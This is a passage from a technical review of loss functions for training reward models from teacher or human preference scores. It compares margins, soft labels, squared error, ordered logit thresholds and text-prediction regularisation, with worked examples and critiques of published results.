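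Zhou and colleagues give no such constant in their formula for LSAM. Without one, the soft label is already 0.95 at a score gap of 3 and 0.98 at 4, so most of the scale produces a nearly binary label. That could explain why their LSAM students score so close to the plain ones.

Margins need tuning as well. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) scales the margin by a coefficient $\alpha$ in the loss, $-\log\sigma(\Delta-\alpha m)$. Developers have used very different ranges of margins. Padmakumar and colleagues kept theirs between 0 and 1, citing the Llama 2 experiments, where the larger set of margins went up to 3. Scores from 1 to 10 can produce a margin of 9. With a margin that large, the gradient stays above 99% of its maximum until the reward gap passes 4, so up to that point it barely depends on how well the student is already doing. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward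 Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) concludes that a good margin separates strong answers from weak ones without penalising subtle differences too heavily, and derives its margins from the reward model's confidence instead of fixing them by hand.

Squared error does not depend on interpreting the scores as probabilities, so no scale is wrong in the same sense. Doubling every score doubles the rewards that fit best and leaves the ranking unchanged, but it quadruples the loss for a given relative error. This matters when the developer adds another term to the loss, as RM-Distiller does. The scale also matters in reinforcement learning if the policy's training weighs the reward against a fixed penalty for drifting from the starting model. With squared error on each answer, the average score matters too. A newly added scoring layer typically starts with rewards near zero, so if the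 teacher's scores average 7, the early updates mostly raise all the rewards together. Subtracting the average score from every target avoids this.

### What noisy scores do to each loss

Suppose the student cannot tell a large set of pairs apart, so it has to give them all the same reward gap. The pairs have the same true score gap, but the teacher's recorded gap varies. The table gives the reward gap that minimises each loss in three cases. When the recorded gap is negative, the teacher has preferred the wrong answer, and the margin, weight and label all favour that answer.

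| Loss | True gap 1, recorded as 3 or −1 equally often | True gap 6, recorded as 8 or 4 equally often | True gap 1, recorded as 1 in 90% of pairs and −9 in 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 0 | Unlimited | 2.2 |
| Margin | 1.0 | Unlimited | 3.1 |
| Weight | 1.1 | Unlimited | 0 |
| Soft label | 0.45 | 4.7 | 0.65 |
| Squared error on the gap | 1.0 | 6.0 | 0 |

In the first two cases, the errors are symmetrical and squared error recovers the true gap, because the average minimizes that loss. Soft labels give a gap that is too small because the sigmoid flattens out, so an overestimate raises the label by less than an equal underestimate lowers it. The Bradley-Terry losses give sensible results only when some of the labels contradict each other. In the first case, the teacher picks each answer half the time, so the plain loss gives no signal about which is better, but the margin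 and the weight still reflect that the teacher's verdicts for the better answer are more emphatic.

The last case is a teacher that is usually exact but occasionally makes a gross error, such as rating a long, incorrect solution as correct. With squared error or the weighted loss, one recorded gap of −9 cancels nine correct gaps of 1, and the student learns no preference. Soft labels lose about a third of the true gap. The margin loss makes the gap too large, because 90% of the pairs still push it wider and nothing in the loss stops it at 1.

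The difference comes from the gradients. When the reward gap is 1 and the recorded gap is −9, the gradient of the squared error has a magnitude of 20, while the gradients of the plain, margin and soft-label losses can never exceed 1 in magnitude. A Huber loss, which is quadratic for small misses and linear for large ones, would limit the damage from large errors while still averaging out small ones. A developer could also ask the teacher to rescore any pair on which the student and teacher disagree widely.

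Squared error on each answer also trains the student to copy teacher errors that shift both scores equally. If the teacher scores both answers to a prompt two points too high, the score gap is still correct and the other losses are unaffected, but the per-answer loss trains the student toward the inflated scores.

Wang and colleagues saw some of these effects on Anthropic's human preference data. When they trained only on the 10% of pairs with the strongest preferences, the training loss quickly fell to nearly zero while the loss on held-out pairs rose. Adding a margin helped only slightly, label smoothing helped much more, and combining the two worked best. Smoothing helped more than the margin because it gives every pair the same soft label, which sets a finite target for the reward gap, such as 2.2 for a label of 0.9.

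On the full dataset, students trained with the plain loss or with a margin improved on the original validation set until about 4,500 steps, then got worse. Their accuracy also fluctuated on two cleaner sets that Wang and colleagues built with GPT-4's labels. Keeping the margin and smoothing the labels of pairs with a negative average gap made the results more stable. The training labels came from crowdworkers, so a student trained on a teacher's more consistent labels may overfit less in this way. But it is more exposed to errors that the teacher repeats, which no loss in the table corrects.

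### The margin in Llama 2 and Llama 3

The margin came into common use through human grades. For Llama 2, Meta's annotators chose the better of two answers and graded it "significantly better", "better", "slightly better", or "negligibly better or unsure". Touvron and colleagues collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons. They tried margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four grades, as well as a set of smaller margins.

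They report that the margin made the helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs where one answer was clearly better. The size of the margin made little difference, with average agreement with annotators at 62.9% for large margins and 63.0% for small ones. With large margins, the model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the "significantly better" pairs, 67.5% of the "better" pairs, 60.5% of the "slightly better" pairs and 54.3% of the near ties. Small margins did slightly better on the near ties, at 55.0%. This fits the formula, since a margin has the most effect on pairs with clear differences, but a difference of 0.7 points is too small to confirm it.

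Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on the clearly different pairs matters most for improving the policy. They also found that adding the margin split the rewards into two groups, one high and one low, and that larger margins made the split more pronounced. One would expect this from a loss that keeps pushing clearly different answers apart. They warn that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change in the reward distribution, and recommend more work on calibration.

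Meta dropped the margin a year later. Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues (2024) write in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* that its benefit diminished as they added data. One possible reason is that, with enough comparisons, disagreement among annotators already shows how strong the preferences are. If so, the result applies less to teacher models, whose labels are much more consistent, and their grades could remain useful even with enough data to make human grades redundant.

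### Results with a teacher's scores

Zhou and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of these losses for learning from a teacher, because they trained the same three-billion-parameter student with most of them, though not the weighted loss. The table shows their results for the unlabelled scenario, without refined pairs or generative regularisation.

| Loss | RewardBench, GPT-4o | RewardBench, Qwen3-14B | RM-Bench Hard, GPT-4o | RM-Bench Hard, Qwen3-14B |
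|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 70.3 | 71.8 | 13.6 | 19.8 |
| Margin | 70.4 | 72.8 | 17.5 | 26.3 |
| Soft label (LSAM) | 71.6 | 72.5 | 22.2 | 24.6 |
| Squared error on each answer | 74.5 | 74.0 | 17.1 | 19.9 |
| Squared error on the gap | 72.7 | 75.7 | 19.0 | 25.3 |

On RewardBench, squared error on each answer leads by 1.8 points with GPT-4o as the teacher, and squared error on the gap leads by 1.7 points with Qwen3-14B. These single training runs are too noisy to show which of the two is better. Both kinds of squared error gain between 2.2 and 4.2 points over the plain loss, which is modest evidence that they help. The evidence is somewhat stronger because both beat every Bradley-Terry loss with both teachers. The gains from margins and soft labels, between 0.1 and 1.3 points, are not distinguishable from zero.

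Scores on individual sections changed more than the averages did. With Qwen3-14B as teacher, the margin raised Chat by 6.7 points and Safety by 7.5 but lowered Reasoning by 13.1. With GPT-4o, squared error on each answer had a higher average than squared error on the gap because it did better on Chat Hard and Reasoning, though it did slightly worse on the other two sections. Changes this large in one section suggest that another run could change the order of the averages.

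Squared error on the gap is the first step in RM-Distiller's ablation. Besides the gains of 2.4 and 3.9 points on RewardBench, it raised the RM-Bench average from 55.9 to 57.3 with GPT-4o and from 56.7 to 59.5 with Qwen3-14B. Most of this came from Hard, which rose by about 5.5 points with each teacher, while Easy fell by a point or less. This is plausibly because the score gap limits how much the student can reward style. If a heavily formatted answer scores 8 and a plain one 7, and the student adds 3 points for formatting alone, its reward gap is too wide and squared error narrows it. With a binary label, the same student would rank the pair correctly and would learn to value formatting even more. The effect is limited, since a student that scores 19.0 or 25.3 on Hard still prefers the more elaborate answer in most cases, and per-answer regression barely changed the Hard score with Qwen3-14B.

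The methods rank differently in the labelled scenario, where Zhou and colleagues started from the dataset's own pairs and labels. The margin scored 78.6 with GPT-4o and 79.9 with Qwen3-14B, ahead of LSAM at 77.0 and 79.3 and per-answer regression at 75.2 and 78.4. They did not report squared error on the gap alone here. The plain student scored 73.8, but it had no teacher. It may therefore have trained on pairs that the other methods dropped because their teacher disagreed with the label, and some of the margin's apparent gain could come from dropping those pairs.

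The filter may also explain why the margin loss did better than the other two. It keeps only pairs on which the teacher and an independent label agree, so few of the labels should be wrong. A loss that always widens the gap between the two rewards does less harm when the order is nearly always right. An easy test would be to apply the same filter to the unlabelled pairs, using a second teacher in place of the independent label.

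Comparisons using human grades have no clear winner either. Afsharrad and colleagues compared margins, weights and soft labels on the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets, where annotators marked how much better one answer was. They trained three base models of seven to eight billion parameters on each dataset, for six comparisons. On the RewardBench average, weights came first in three of the six, soft labels in two and margins in one. On RM-Bench, margins came first in three, weights in two and soft labels in one. On HelpSteer2 alone, soft labels scored 8 points below margins with Llama-3.1-8B and nearly 4 points above them with Zephyr-7B.

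Such reversals make it hard to recommend any of the three losses from one experiment. They may also reflect the constants, which the developer sets by hand. Typical soft labels for four grades are 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, which correspond to reward gaps of 2.9, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6. These values don't come from the data, and different ones could change which loss performs best.

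## Learning from the data what each grade is worth

Margins, weights and soft labels all require someone to decide how much more "better" is worth than "slightly better". Afsharrad and colleagues propose learning this from the data instead. They treat grades as ordinal, meaning that the grades have an order but no known distances between them, like survey answers that run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They apply the ordered logit model, which statisticians often use for such data, to the student's reward gap.

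### Cutting the reward gap into grades

Suppose annotators grade each pair from −3 to 3, where 3 means that the first answer is much better, −3 that the second is much better, and 0 that the two are about equal. Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the first answer minus that of the second. The model treats the annotator as perceiving $\Delta$ with some random noise added. Six thresholds divide the number line into seven segments, one for each grade, and the annotator reports the grade of the segment in which the noisy gap lands. The chance of a grade whose segment runs from $a$ to $b$ is

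$$P = \sigma(b-\Delta) - \sigma(a-\Delta).$$

When the reward gap is 1 and the thresholds are ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3, grade 1 covers the interval from 0.5 to 1.5. Its probability is $\sigma(0.5)-\sigma(-0.5)$, or 0.24. The table gives the probabilities for all seven grades.

| Grade | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment | below −3 | −3 to −1.5 | −1.5 to −0.5 | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1.5 to 3 | above 3 |
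| Chance | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.12 |

Grade 2 is slightly more likely than grade 1, even though the gap lies in the middle of grade 1's segment, because grade 2's segment is wider.

The loss is the negative log probability of the recorded grade, and training adjusts the thresholds along with the student's weights. For a segment with two ends, that probability is highest when the gap is at the segment's midpoint. With the thresholds above, grade 0 trains the student toward a gap of 0, grade 1 toward 1, and grade 2 toward 2.25. Grade 3's segment has no upper end, so its loss is $-\log\sigma(\Delta-3)$, the margin loss with a learned margin. The loss therefore narrows the gap on a near tie when it grows too wide, and it keeps widening the gap only for pairs with the strongest grade.

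The symmetric version of the model forces each negative threshold to mirror a positive one, which is correct if swapping the two answers only changes the sign of the grade. The asymmetric version learns all six thresholds separately, so it can account for an annotator's general preference for whichever answer comes first. Averaging a teacher's grades over both orders already makes them symmetric.

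### Why the thresholds need a penalty

In the example, a pair with grade 1 and a gap of 1 has a probability of 0.24. Doubling every reward and every threshold gives a gap of 2 in a segment from 1 to 3, which raises the probability to 0.46. Multiplying the original values by ten raises it to 0.99 and reduces the loss from 1.41 to 0.01, even though the ranking of the answers has not changed.

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every training pair's gap lies in the right segment, scaling up the rewards and thresholds together always lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. A pair in the wrong segment counteracts this, because its loss grows with the scale. But a large model can fit most of its training data, and in their experiments the thresholds kept growing throughout training when there was no penalty. They therefore add $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared thresholds to the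 loss. This keeps the thresholds small, and the rewards too, since most gaps have to fall between thresholds.

Someone still has to choose the penalty $\lambda$. Afsharrad and colleagues tried values from 0 to 10, and the best one depended on the model and the dataset. The method therefore replaces several hand-set numbers with one, and choosing that one does not require deciding what "slightly better" means. The penalty may matter more when the grades come from a teacher, because a teacher's grades are consistent and so probably easier to fit than a crowd's.

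### Results on human grades

Afsharrad and colleagues tested their method in the same six settings as margins, weights and soft labels, with three base models trained on each of the two HelpSteer datasets. People gave the grades in both datasets, so any benefit with a teacher's grades can only be inferred. Besides the two ordered logit versions, they tested an all-threshold loss, which penalises the gap for being on the wrong side of any threshold. The table shows each method's average result over the six settings and the number of settings in which it came first.

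| Method | RewardBench | Times first | RM-Bench | Times first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric | 78.5 | 3 | 63.8 | 4 |
| Ordered logit, asymmetric | 75.1 | 0 | 60.1 | 0 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 0 | 60.7 | 1 |
| Margin | 75.4 | 0 | 62.8 | 1 |
| Weight | 76.8 | 2 | 62.0 | 0 |
| Soft label | 73.8 | 1 | 59.9 | 0 |

The symmetric version came first in only half of the RewardBench settings, and with Zephyr on HelpSteer2 it scored 3.9 points below soft labels, so Afsharrad and colleagues' claim that their methods consistently match or beat the older ones is too strong. The symmetric version still has the highest average score, by 1.7 points on RewardBench and 1.0 on RM-Bench, which makes it the best choice for a developer who has to pick one loss in advance. These results come from single training runs, and the table doesn't include a student trained with the plain Bradley-Terry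 loss, so we can't tell how much the grades themselves contribute.

The all-threshold loss may not have had a fair test. Its printed formula treats grades 0 and 1 identically, so "slightly better" pairs would train the student exactly as ties do. This could be a misprint, but if the code follows the formula, the method's poor results are weak evidence against the idea.

A more direct test is whether the student can predict the grades. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the symmetric student predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time and within two levels 92.9%. Afsharrad and colleagues also took students trained with margins, weights or soft labels, froze them, and then fitted thresholds to their reward gaps. The best of these reached 16.1% for exact grades and 48.7% within one level. They conclude that the thresholds and the student have to be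 trained together.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Picking one of seven grades at random is right 14.3% of the time, and two of the three frozen students did worse than that. The thresholds had been fitted on the pairs that the student had trained on, where reward gaps tend to be larger than on new pairs. The margin student's accuracy within one level fell from 77.8% on the training set to 48.7% on the test set. Fitting the thresholds on a few hundred held-out pairs would be a fairer test and, for a developer who already has a trained reward model, would take much less compute than training again.

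### Fewer errors, and smaller ones?

With Llama-3.1-8B and HelpSteer2, a plain Bradley-Terry student misranked 433 RewardBench pairs, and the symmetric student misranked 282. The average size of these errors, measured as the worse answer's reward minus the better answer's, fell from 3.83 to 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that their student is wrong mainly about close calls.

The size comparison does not support this, because it uses raw rewards, and the paper describes no step that puts the two students on the same scale. The penalty keeps the ordinal student's rewards small, while nothing limits the plain student's. Dividing the plain student's rewards by 7.6 would lower its average error to 0.50 without changing any rankings. A fair comparison would first divide each student's gaps by their typical size over the whole benchmark.

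The drop in the number of errors is better evidence because it does not depend on scale, though it comes from one training run per method. The count of 282 errors is also hard to reconcile with the main results, where the section scores for the same base model and dataset imply roughly 400 or more. The two analyses may have used different checkpoints.

### What happens when the grades are wrong

In one test, Afsharrad and colleagues also corrupted the training grades by moving them up or down one level with equal probability. Even when they did this to every pair, the student scored 84.6 on RewardBench, compared with 84.3 for clean grades. They attribute this to thresholds that absorb systematic bias, but random shifts in both directions are not systematic and tend to cancel out. A one-level shift also never reverses a preference, since it can turn "slightly better" into a tie but not into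 "slightly worse".

The test therefore does not cover a teacher that always errs in the same direction. The model suggests that if a teacher gives a 2 whenever a careful judge would give a 1, the thresholds can move to fit, and the reward gaps need not change. The thresholds cannot adjust in this way for a teacher that always favours the first answer, because they are symmetric and cannot shift to one side.

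Replacing grades with random ones did more harm. The RewardBench score fell to 80.4 with a quarter of the grades replaced, 75.7 with half and 72.2 with three quarters.

The shift test also happens to show how noisy the scores are. Corrupting 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the grades gave scores of 82.8, 82.9, 80.8 and 84.6, with no trend, and the score on the Reasoning section rose from 72.6 at 75% to 88.1 at 100%. Most of the differences between losses in the main comparison are no larger than these variations.

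### Why graded labels should need less data

Afsharrad and colleagues call soft labels a heuristic because nothing explains how annotators would produce them. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) offer an explanation in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. They give each grade a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.5 for a tie, and assume that the average number annotators give to a pair equals the share of people who prefer the first answer. This is the usual assumption behind the Bradley-Terry loss for binary labels, but for finer scales it holds only if annotators and the developer understand the numbers the same way. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest defining the numbers in the instructions, for example by stating that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer this answer. A developer could put the same definition in a teacher's prompt.

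Suppose that 80% of people prefer the first answer. A binary label is then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, and its variance is 0.16. If annotators can also report a tie, they can reach the same average by giving 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4, which lowers the variance to 0.06. On a scale that includes 0.8, they can give that grade every time, and the variance is zero. The gradient of the soft-label loss is $\sigma(\Delta)$ minus the label, so the student's average gradient is the same in all three cases, and only the noise around that average decreases.

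Liu and colleagues turn this into a theorem about Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit noise. To calculate it, one multiplies the loss on each training pair by a random +1 or −1 and finds the largest average any model in the class can reach. A lower value gives a tighter guarantee that a model will do as well on new pairs as on its training data. Under their assumption, the complexity with graded labels is never higher than with binary labels and never lower than with the exact preference rates. The theorem does not quantify the benefit, and with enough data, all the scales lead to the same student.

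The theory also covers distillation. For any teacher, training on its probabilities gives a complexity no higher than training on verdicts sampled from them. But this removes only sampling noise. If the teacher gives 0.9 where the true rate is 0.6, a finer scale reproduces that error more precisely, and more data does not correct it.

### An experiment with simulated grades

Testing the theory requires pairs with known preference rates, so Liu and colleagues simulated the rates. They scored the pairs in a Skywork preference dataset with a 27-billion-parameter reward model, converted each score gap to a probability, and treated that probability as the true preference rate. They then drew binary, three-level and five-level labels from these probabilities and trained two small student models on the labels with the soft-label loss. The table gives RewardBench accuracy, averaged over five training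 runs.

| Labels | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 76.7 | 82.4 |
| Three levels | 80.2 | 85.8 |
| Five levels | 81.0 | 85.8 |
| Full probability | 81.9 | 87.0 |

Full probabilities beat binary labels by about five points, several times the variation between runs. Adding a tie to the binary scale produced most of that gain. But on held-out pairs from the training dataset, the difference between full probabilities and binary labels was only about half a point.

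Since the grades came from a model, this experiment is closer to learning from a teacher than anything in the HelpSteer comparison. But it probably overstates the gain, because Liu and colleagues sampled each binary label from the pair's probability, so a pair with a probability of 0.7 got the less likely label 30% of the time. A teacher that always returns its more likely verdict doesn't make these random errors, so its binary labels are much less noisy.

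In a second experiment, they held the number of pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Replacing a quarter to three quarters of the pairs with ties changed RewardBench accuracy by less than two points, with no clear direction, but greatly changed the size of the reward gaps. The Gemma student's cross-entropy against the 27-billion-parameter model's probabilities was 6.48 without ties and 0.58 when half of the pairs were ties. A cross-entropy of 6.48 means that the student was extremely confident on many pairs where it should not have been, which could not be seen from accuracy alone. A student trained only on ties learned nothing, since giving every answer the same reward fits such data perfectly.

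### Predicting a distribution of ratings

The ordered logit model attaches grades to pairs. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) attaches them to single answers. Its reward model has no scoring layer. It reads an answer and assigns a probability to each of the number tokens from 1 to 9, and the average rating serves as the reward. For training, the probability that the preferred answer wins is the chance that a rating drawn from its distribution is higher than one drawn from the other answer's:

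$$P(y_w \succ y_l) = \sum_{i>j} p_w(i)\,p_l(j).$$

Suppose the student gives `L[-1]` ratings of 7, 8 and 9 with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and gives `L[len(L)-1]` the same ratings with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The first answer wins with probability 0.39, loses with probability 0.24 and ties with probability 0.37. The training loss is minus the log of 0.39, because a tie does not count as a win.

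With binary labels alone, this method, like the Bradley-Terry loss, ignores how close two answers are in quality. Training pushes the preferred answer's rating toward 9 and the other's toward 1, even if both are correct lines of Python, and the scale only limits the gap to 8. The paper addresses this with region flooding tuning, which labels each answer good, normal or bad and reserves ratings of 7 to 9 for good answers, 4 to 6 for normal ones and 1 to 3 for bad ones. If both answers are good, only outcomes with both ratings between 7 and 9 count as wins, so the best-fitting gap is at most 2.

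On a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, replacing the new loss with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points across the benchmarks. The quality labels had mixed effects. On general data, which an AI system labeled and people lightly corrected, they raised the same model's score on a test of verifiable correctness from 66.1 to 67.3 but lowered its RewardBench score from 91.3 to 88.9. On role-playing data, which people labeled carefully, they improved a seven-billion-parameter model on all four measures. The paper attributes the difference to noise in the AI labels. If that is right, quality labels from a teacher need checking before they are used in the loss.

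### Asking which preference is stronger

People and language models are often inconsistent when they assign numbers, but they may find it easier to say which of two differences is larger. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, build margins from such judgements. A judge sees two pairs, each with its preferred answer marked, and says which preference is stronger. In the Python example, preferring `L[-1]` to `L[0]` is stronger than preferring it to `L[len(L)-1]`. The student's current gap on the weaker pair then becomes the margin for the stronger one:

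$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_{\text{strong}} - \Delta_{\text{weak}}).$$

Chittepu and colleagues treat $\Delta_{\text{weak}}$ as a constant during each update, because otherwise the student could lower the loss by ranking the weaker pair in the wrong order. They also limit the margin to a fixed range and calculate it with a slowly changing copy of the model, to keep the loss from growing out of control.

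A pair therefore affects the weights only when it is the stronger of the two. If the developer matches pairs at random, near ties are rarely the stronger pair, so training does little to widen their gaps. When Chittepu and colleagues instead made every pair the stronger one equally often, the reward model ranked more near ties correctly, and its accuracy on held-out pairs was 80.0%, compared with 71.1% for random matching. But the resulting policy was worse. It beat a baseline policy on 57.8% of prompts, while the policy from random matching beat the same baseline on 62.4%.

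These experiments used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so they do not show that the method improves reward models. In the version closest to learning from a teacher, GPT-4.1-mini compared random pairs drawn from 5,000 preferences. RewardBench scores were about the same for every method. The method's policy beat the plain DPO policy on 62.2% of prompts, while a policy trained with margins from existing scores beat it on 56.9%. This difference is larger than the variation over six runs, but the judge was another reward model, which agreed with GPT-4.1-mini on only 69% of prompts.

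A teacher that already gives numerical scores also provides this ordering without extra labeling, since larger score gaps mark stronger preferences. Asking for comparisons makes more sense when the scores are so coarse that many gaps are equal.

### Margins from the student's own predictions

*ChARM* (Fang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) computes a margin without needing anyone to grade the pairs. It trains reward models for role-playing, where a language model speaks as a fictional or real character. The student keeps its ability to predict text, and the margin is its prediction loss on the rejected answer minus its loss on the preferred one. A pair has more influence on training when the margin is positive, meaning the student predicts the preferred answer better, and less when the margin is negative, on the theory that the label may be wrong.

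As printed, the prediction loss sums over all the tokens in an answer, so length can outweigh everything else. At an average loss of 1 per token, a preferred answer that is 30 tokens longer than an equally natural rejected one gets a margin of −30, which effectively removes the pair from training. If it is 30 tokens shorter, the margin is +30 and the pair's pull stays near its maximum. This would teach the student to prefer short answers. Dividing each loss by the number of tokens would avoid the problem.

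Using the margin also assumes that a student that predicts good answers well can recognise them. To support this assumption, Fang and colleagues add a second loss term that trains the student to keep predicting text. They report a 13% improvement over the Bradley-Terry model in ranking answers, but the full method also adds training pairs that the reward model selects from unlabelled data, so it is unclear how much the margin contributed.

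## Keeping the reward model close to the teacher's own text

In ChARM, Fang and colleagues keep the student able to predict text so that they can compute a margin from its predictions. RM-Distiller keeps this ability because a student trained only to score may lose some of what it learned about language and then misjudge answers unlike those in its training pairs.

### How training to score can do damage

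At each token, a language model computes a hidden state, a long list of numbers, and its output layer converts that state into probabilities for the next token. A model that can continue "`L[-1]` returns the" correctly must have some information about Python indexing in that state. A reward model reads the same state through a new scoring layer, in the simplest case $r = v \cdot h$, where $h$ is the hidden state at the last token and $v$ is a list of weights that start out random. The gradients of the Bradley-Terry loss with respect to the two hidden states are

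$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_w} = -\sigma(-\Delta)\,v, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_l} = \sigma(-\Delta)\,v.$$

Training therefore moves the hidden states of preferred answers along $v$ and those of rejected answers the opposite way. At the start, the direction of $v$ has no meaning. If length alone can separate the training pairs, nothing in the loss preserves the information about indexing.

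*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) analyses this problem for linear models. It proves that when the original features are good and the new data differ greatly from the training data, training the whole model gives larger errors on the new data than training only the output layer. On data similar to the training data, training the whole model gives smaller errors. Training the output layer first and the rest afterwards reduces this trade-off, because $v$ is no longer random when the hidden states begin to change.

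Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, looked for the same pattern in reward models. They trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference pairs, and tested on held-out pairs from it and on HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, which have different prompts and answers. The table gives accuracy in percent. Two of its rows include the text loss they propose as a remedy.

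| Training pairs | What they trained | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Scoring layer only | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Whole model | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | Whole model, with text loss | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 400,000 | Scoring layer only | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Whole model | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Whole model, with text loss | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

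With 8,000 pairs, training the whole model gained 3.9 points on familiar pairs and lost 3.7 on HHH-Alignment. The score on MT-Bench, the other unfamiliar set, barely changed. With 400,000 pairs, training the whole model was better on every set. The damage seems to occur mainly with small training sets, such as the 10,000 samples in RM-Distiller. Yang and colleagues infer the damage from these scores and do not measure how well the student still predicts text.

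### A text-prediction loss beside the scoring loss

The remedy is to keep the original output layer and train it to predict text while the new layer learns to score. Both layers take the same hidden states as input, so these states have to remain useful for both tasks.

The idea predates its use in general reward models. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained models to estimate whether a solution to a school mathematics problem was correct. They called adding a text-prediction loss "a strict improvement", reasoning that a model that better understood the language of solutions should be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the same year, *Generate & Rank* (2021) reported 85.4% accuracy on another set of mathematics problems when one model learned to write and rank solutions together, and 83.2% when the two tasks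 were trained separately.

Yang and colleagues brought the method to preference pairs under the name GRM. Their loss is $(1-a)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + a\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$, with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\log\sigma\big(0.1\,\log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi(y_w \mid x)$ is the probability that the output layer assigns to the whole preferred answer, and $a$ is 0.01 by default. For an answer of ordinary length, $\log\pi$ is a large negative number, and the loss is then almost exactly a tenth of the usual negative log-likelihood.

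They arrive at this term by imagining an opponent. Suppose a policy tries to earn as much reward as it can, minus a penalty for leaving a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the reward model trains to keep that total low. The best such policy is known exactly:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/b}}{Z(x)},$$

where $b$ is the strength of the penalty and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The total it earns on a prompt is $b\log Z(x)$, which equals $r(x,y) - b\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ for any answer $y$. Take the preferred answers for $y$ and shift the rewards so that these answers average zero. Keeping the opponent's total low then means raising $\log\pi^*(y_w \mid x)$, which is a text-prediction loss.

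In this derivation the reward determines $\pi^*$. Yang and colleagues then replace $\pi^*$ with a separate output layer that shares only the hidden states with the reward, so the derivation motivates the method but does not prove that it works. They also tried a simplified loss that acts directly on the rewards, which did not help when they used 40,000 pairs. The benefit probably comes from the shared hidden states, not the imagined opponent.

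The gains were larger on unfamiliar data and with fewer pairs, as the explanation predicts. With 40,000 pairs, the text loss raised a two-billion-parameter student from 68.8 to 71.5 on familiar pairs and from 70.3 to 78.7 on HHH-Alignment. On RewardBench, a version with a linear scoring layer raised a seven-billion-parameter student from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000 pairs and from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000. About six of the ten points gained with 40,000 pairs came from the Reasoning section, where the score rose from 57.9 to 82.5. Label smoothing without the text loss reached 79.7 on that section, so that part of the gain is not specific to the method.

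### RM-Distiller's version

For generative regularisation, Zhou and colleagues train the student's output layer on the teacher's answer instead of the preferred one. The teacher has already written the answer as the reference for contrastive refinement, so the step requires no new text. For a teacher's answer $y_T$ of $L$ tokens, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\Big[-\alpha\log P_\phi(y_T^t) + \beta\sum_{v} P_T(v)\log\frac{P_T(v)}{P_\phi(v)}\Big].$$

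Here $P_\phi$ and $P_T$ are the student's and the teacher's probabilities for the next token, given the prompt and the answer so far, and $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary. The first term is the negative log-likelihood of the token that the teacher actually wrote. The other is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's and is zero when they match. The total loss is

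$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,(\Delta-g)^2 + \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}.$$

Zhou and colleagues set $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to 0.2 each, which leaves 0.6 for the scoring loss.

In the Python example, the teacher's answer mentions negative indexing, "with -1 representing the last item". Suppose both models are predicting the word after "the", and only three words are possible.

| Next word | Teacher | Student | Teacher × ln(teacher / student) |
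|---|---|---|---|
| last | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.236 |
| final | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.081 |
| rightmost | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 |

The last column adds up to a KL divergence of 0.085. The teacher wrote "last", so the log-likelihood term is $-\ln 0.5 = 0.693$, and the weighted penalty for this token is $0.2 \times 0.693 + 0.2 \times 0.085 = 0.156$.

The log-likelihood term treats "final" as wrong and keeps raising the probability of "last" toward 1, while the KL term stops at 0.7. If the teacher drew its words from these exact probabilities, "last" would be the target only 70% of the time, and both terms would lead to the same probabilities, with less noise from the KL term. But Zhou and colleagues sample Qwen3-14B at a temperature of 0.7, which sharpens the distribution, and keep only the most likely words that together reach 80%. At that temperature "last" rises to 81%, so it is the only word kept. The log-likelihood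 term then pulls toward 1, and with equal weights the two terms settle at 0.85.

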